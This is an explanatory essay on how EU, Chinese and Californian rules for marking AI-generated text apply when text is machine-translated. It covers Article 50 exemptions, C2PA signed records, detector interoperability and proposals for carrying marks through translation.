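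The translation service doesn't seem to have broken any rule. The exemption covers its output, the pasted text had no metadata to preserve, and nobody marketed the service as a way to remove marks. But if the service also shortened the article or rewrote it for local readers, the result would need its own mark.

The answer might be different if the editor had asked the chatbot to write the article and then translate it. The second exception applies to input provided by the deployer, the Act's term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. Here the system wrote the original, so the French version looks more like a second piece of AI-generated text than an edit of the editor's material. The guidelines don't cover this case. Anthropic would mark Claude's French text either way, because it marks translations too, but another provider could claim the exemption.

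The news site has duties of its own. Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which clearly include a council's road plan. This duty applies whether or not a watermark survived, but not if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the guidelines, the review must at least include checking the facts, so a quick look at the grammar isn't enough.

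The exception no longer applies if someone makes substantive use of AI after an editor has signed off the text. It is unclear whether translation counts as substantive, because the same guidelines treat it as a minor alteration when they discuss watermarks. One of the Commission's examples of properly reviewed text is an article that a person wrote and an AI helped to translate, and whose translation somebody then checked. This suggests that an editor who checked only the English version should check the French one too, and that a machine translation can need a visible label even when it doesn't need a watermark.

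A social media platform that then carries the article has no duty under Article 50 merely for distributing it. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, but this article has already lost its mark.

Therefore, probably nobody is in breach, as long as the editor checked the French text properly and the site takes responsibility for it. French readers would then have no way of learning that an AI wrote the article. That may be acceptable for news, where an accountable editor gives readers some protection, but it is less satisfactory when a student submits a translated essay. The guidelines treat homework written with AI as purely personal use, so the student has no duty under the Act to label it, and the school would have to rely on its own rules.

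### Deadlines and the status of the guidelines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act shortly before that date. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

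Providers don't have to mark anything their systems generated before August. So for years to come, an unmarked text could be human writing, AI writing from before the deadline, or AI writing that has lost its mark.

The next date in the Code is 2 February 2027, when signatories need a way for their detectors to work together. They can choose among several designs:

- a common interface that sends a text to the relevant detectors;
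- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a group of providers;
- another solution that works about as well.

Translation would probably remove the signpost along with the watermark, because in plain text the signpost would have to be part of the wording or consist of hidden characters. Someone checking the translation would then have to query every provider's detector, and each extra detector adds to the risk of a false positive, as each extra language does for STEAM. With ten independent detectors, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.1% for each, so each would detect fewer marked texts.

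In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission approved only the content of the guidelines, although law firms have described them as final. Formal adoption was to follow once all the language versions were ready, and the guidelines would apply only from then.

The Commission's web page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as "adopted". However, the page gives only the July publication date, and it offers the text in all of the EU's 24 official languages except Romanian. The Commission may have formally adopted the guidelines since then, but the page doesn't confirm it.

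Adopting the guidelines would not make them binding. The exemption for translation depends on the Commission's reading of the phrase about not substantially altering the input, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what that phrase means. Still, a regulator would find it awkward to fine a company for following the Commission's own example.

### Signed records for text

The Code's other main type of mark, digitally signed metadata, usually means C2PA. A C2PA record, called a manifest, works roughly as follows:

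1. The software that makes a file writes a list of statements about it, such as the name of the program and whether an AI generated the content.
2. It computes a hash of the content and adds it to the list.
3. It signs the list with a private key and includes a certificate that shows whose key it is.
4. Anyone who checks the file later computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, and verifies the signature.

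A PDF can hold the record inside the file, and some other formats can keep it in a separate file or at a web address. Recent versions of the C2PA specification also describe a way to embed the record in plain text as a string of invisible Unicode characters. This takes about one hidden character for each byte, so a 3,000-byte record would add more characters than a 400-word article contains. Many programs strip these characters when someone pastes the text, and a translator has no reason to reproduce them.

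Changing a single comma changes the hash, so even a record that stayed attached to an article through translation would no longer be valid. This strictness is necessary because otherwise anyone could alter a newspaper's signed article and pass it off as the newspaper's own.

The translator can make a new record instead. C2PA allows a file to list its source as an "ingredient" and has a standard label for translation. The record for the French article could then link to the English original, including the original's statement that an AI wrote it, and add that a named service translated it. Each later translation service could add its own step, so the record would preserve the text's history no matter how few of the original words remained.

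Keeping a provenance record through a chain of translations depends on cooperation at every step. The first provider has to sign a file, the user has to submit that file and not just its text, and each translator has to read the old record and write a new one. The translator's signature also proves only that the service made the claims in its record, so a reader who doubts that the translation is faithful still has to compare it with the source.

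C2PA can also use a watermark as a key to an online database to find a record that has become separated from its content. This is useful for images that lose their metadata when uploaded. It doesn't solve the problem for translated text, because the watermark would have to survive the translation.

### China and California

China relies more on labels that people can read. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers of chatbots and writing tools to put a visible notice at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle of a text, or to display one prominently in the interface around it. Providers must also add a hidden label to file metadata, with details such as the provider's name and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

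The Chinese rules also require platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden label, and people who post AI-generated content to declare it. If a platform finds no label but detects other signs of AI generation, it must tell readers that it suspects the content is AI-generated. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

A visible notice has an advantage over a watermark when a text is translated, because the notice is translated too. If the first line of a Chinese article states that an AI wrote it, an ordinary translator will put that line into English, and competent translators will preserve it through any number of languages. But anyone can easily delete the line, and a notice in the chat interface isn't copied with the text. Visible labels are therefore better suited to honest users than to people who want to hide where a text came from. A user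 can also ask for a version without a visible label by accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

The Chinese Measures don't expressly exempt translation, and it's unclear whether a machine translation of a human-written text counts as AI-generated content. The Measures may therefore require labels in cases where the EU guidelines don't.

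California's AI Transparency Act sets no requirements for text. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. An amendment passed in October 2025 moved the start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. From January 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and bars them from knowingly removing that data.

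| | EU | China | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible label on text | From publishers, for public-interest text without human review and editorial responsibility | From providers of chatbots and writing tools | Not required |
| Hidden mark in plain text | Watermark over 200 tokens, under the Code | Watermark encouraged | Not required |
| Hidden mark in text files | Signed metadata and a watermark, under the Code | Metadata | Not required |
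| Machine translation | Exempt from marking, according to the guidelines | No express exemption | Text not covered |

A company that serves all three markets could apply its European watermark everywhere, as Anthropic does, or only in the EU, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT by default.

### Publishing detection rates

The easiest improvement would be for providers to publish how often their detectors find a mark after translation, broken down by language and number of translations. The Code already requires internal tests and encourages signatories to develop public benchmarks and shared datasets. With published figures, people with access to a detector could tell how far to trust a negative result, and regulators would have a standard for judging what is technically feasible.

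About 385 marked texts are enough to measure a detection rate to within five percentage points, so testing direct translation from English into the other 23 official EU languages would take roughly 8,900 translations. These would cost less than $30 at the rate Mohamed and Gubri paid for translation by a language model, about 0.3 cents a text. Most of the work would go into checking false positives. To confirm a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, a provider needs about 1,500 unmarked texts in each language, or 36,000 in all, and must be confident that people wrote them.

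Nobody could test every chain, since 506 routes start and end in English and pass through just two other official languages. A provider could sample routes at random and publish only the average for each number of translations. Publishing only averages would also answer the main objection, that the figures would help people remove watermarks. People could use a table of individual routes to choose one, but they would learn little from an average beyond what the published experiments already show.

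Providers may be reluctant to publish because the figures would probably look bad, so the next version of the Code would be more effective if it required publication instead of inviting it.

### Carrying marks through translation

A translation service could also check the text it receives for a watermark and, if it finds one, add a new watermark to its output that means "translated from AI-generated text". It can't keep the original watermark, which depends on words that translation replaces. The Code's commitment to preserve metadata could be extended to watermarks in this way. The exemption could remain for all other text, so the Polish novelist's book would stay unmarked.

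This would be easier if signatories met the February 2027 deadline with a common interface or a shared detector, because a translation service could then check for several providers' marks at once. But the service would need permission to use detectors that are currently restricted to experts, and it would have to send its customers' texts to other companies. The Code requires detection services to delete submitted content immediately, but a law firm translating a confidential contract might still object.

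Errors would be more serious than they are now, because the service would turn a false positive into a real watermark. Suppose it translates a million human-written documents a day. At a combined false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly mark 10,000 of them, and every later check would confirm the mistake. At the stricter rate of 3 in 100,000 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest for KGW, it would wrongly mark about 30. The service should therefore use a very strict threshold, even though it would then miss weakly marked texts.

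Long chains would still lose many marks. If 80% of translation services took part and users chose services at random, only 51% of texts translated three times would keep their marks, even with perfect detection. Anyone who wanted to remove a mark could use a service that didn't take part or run an open model at home. Carrying marks forward would mostly help with people who translate a text because they need it in another language. They are probably the largest group, and their translations reach readers who currently get no warning.

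Translation services could start reading signed metadata in files now. Reading a C2PA record doesn't require a secret key or a statistical test, so it avoids the privacy problem and most of the risk of false positives. Services that translate whole documents, such as those used by companies and public bodies, would be a sensible place to begin.

### Signing originals

Publishers and authors could instead sign the writing they want people to trust. A news agency could sign its English article, then sign each translation it has checked and link it to the original. A reader in Lisbon could confirm that the Portuguese version came from the agency without needing a watermark. This works for any number of languages because the agency creates a new record for each version.

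A signature shows who vouches for a text, but it doesn't prove that a person wrote it, since an agency can sign an article that an AI drafted. A missing signature also means little, because most human writing will never have one and some authors have good reasons to stay anonymous. If readers began to distrust unsigned text, this would mainly harm people without institutional backing.

Signed originals would be more useful for defending against a false accusation. A student who writes in Polish could save signed, timestamped drafts before asking Claude to translate the essay. If a detector later found Claude's watermark in the English version, the drafts would show that a Polish text with the same argument already existed. A cheat could also generate the Polish drafts with an AI, so a teacher would still need to look at how the drafts developed and talk to the student about them.
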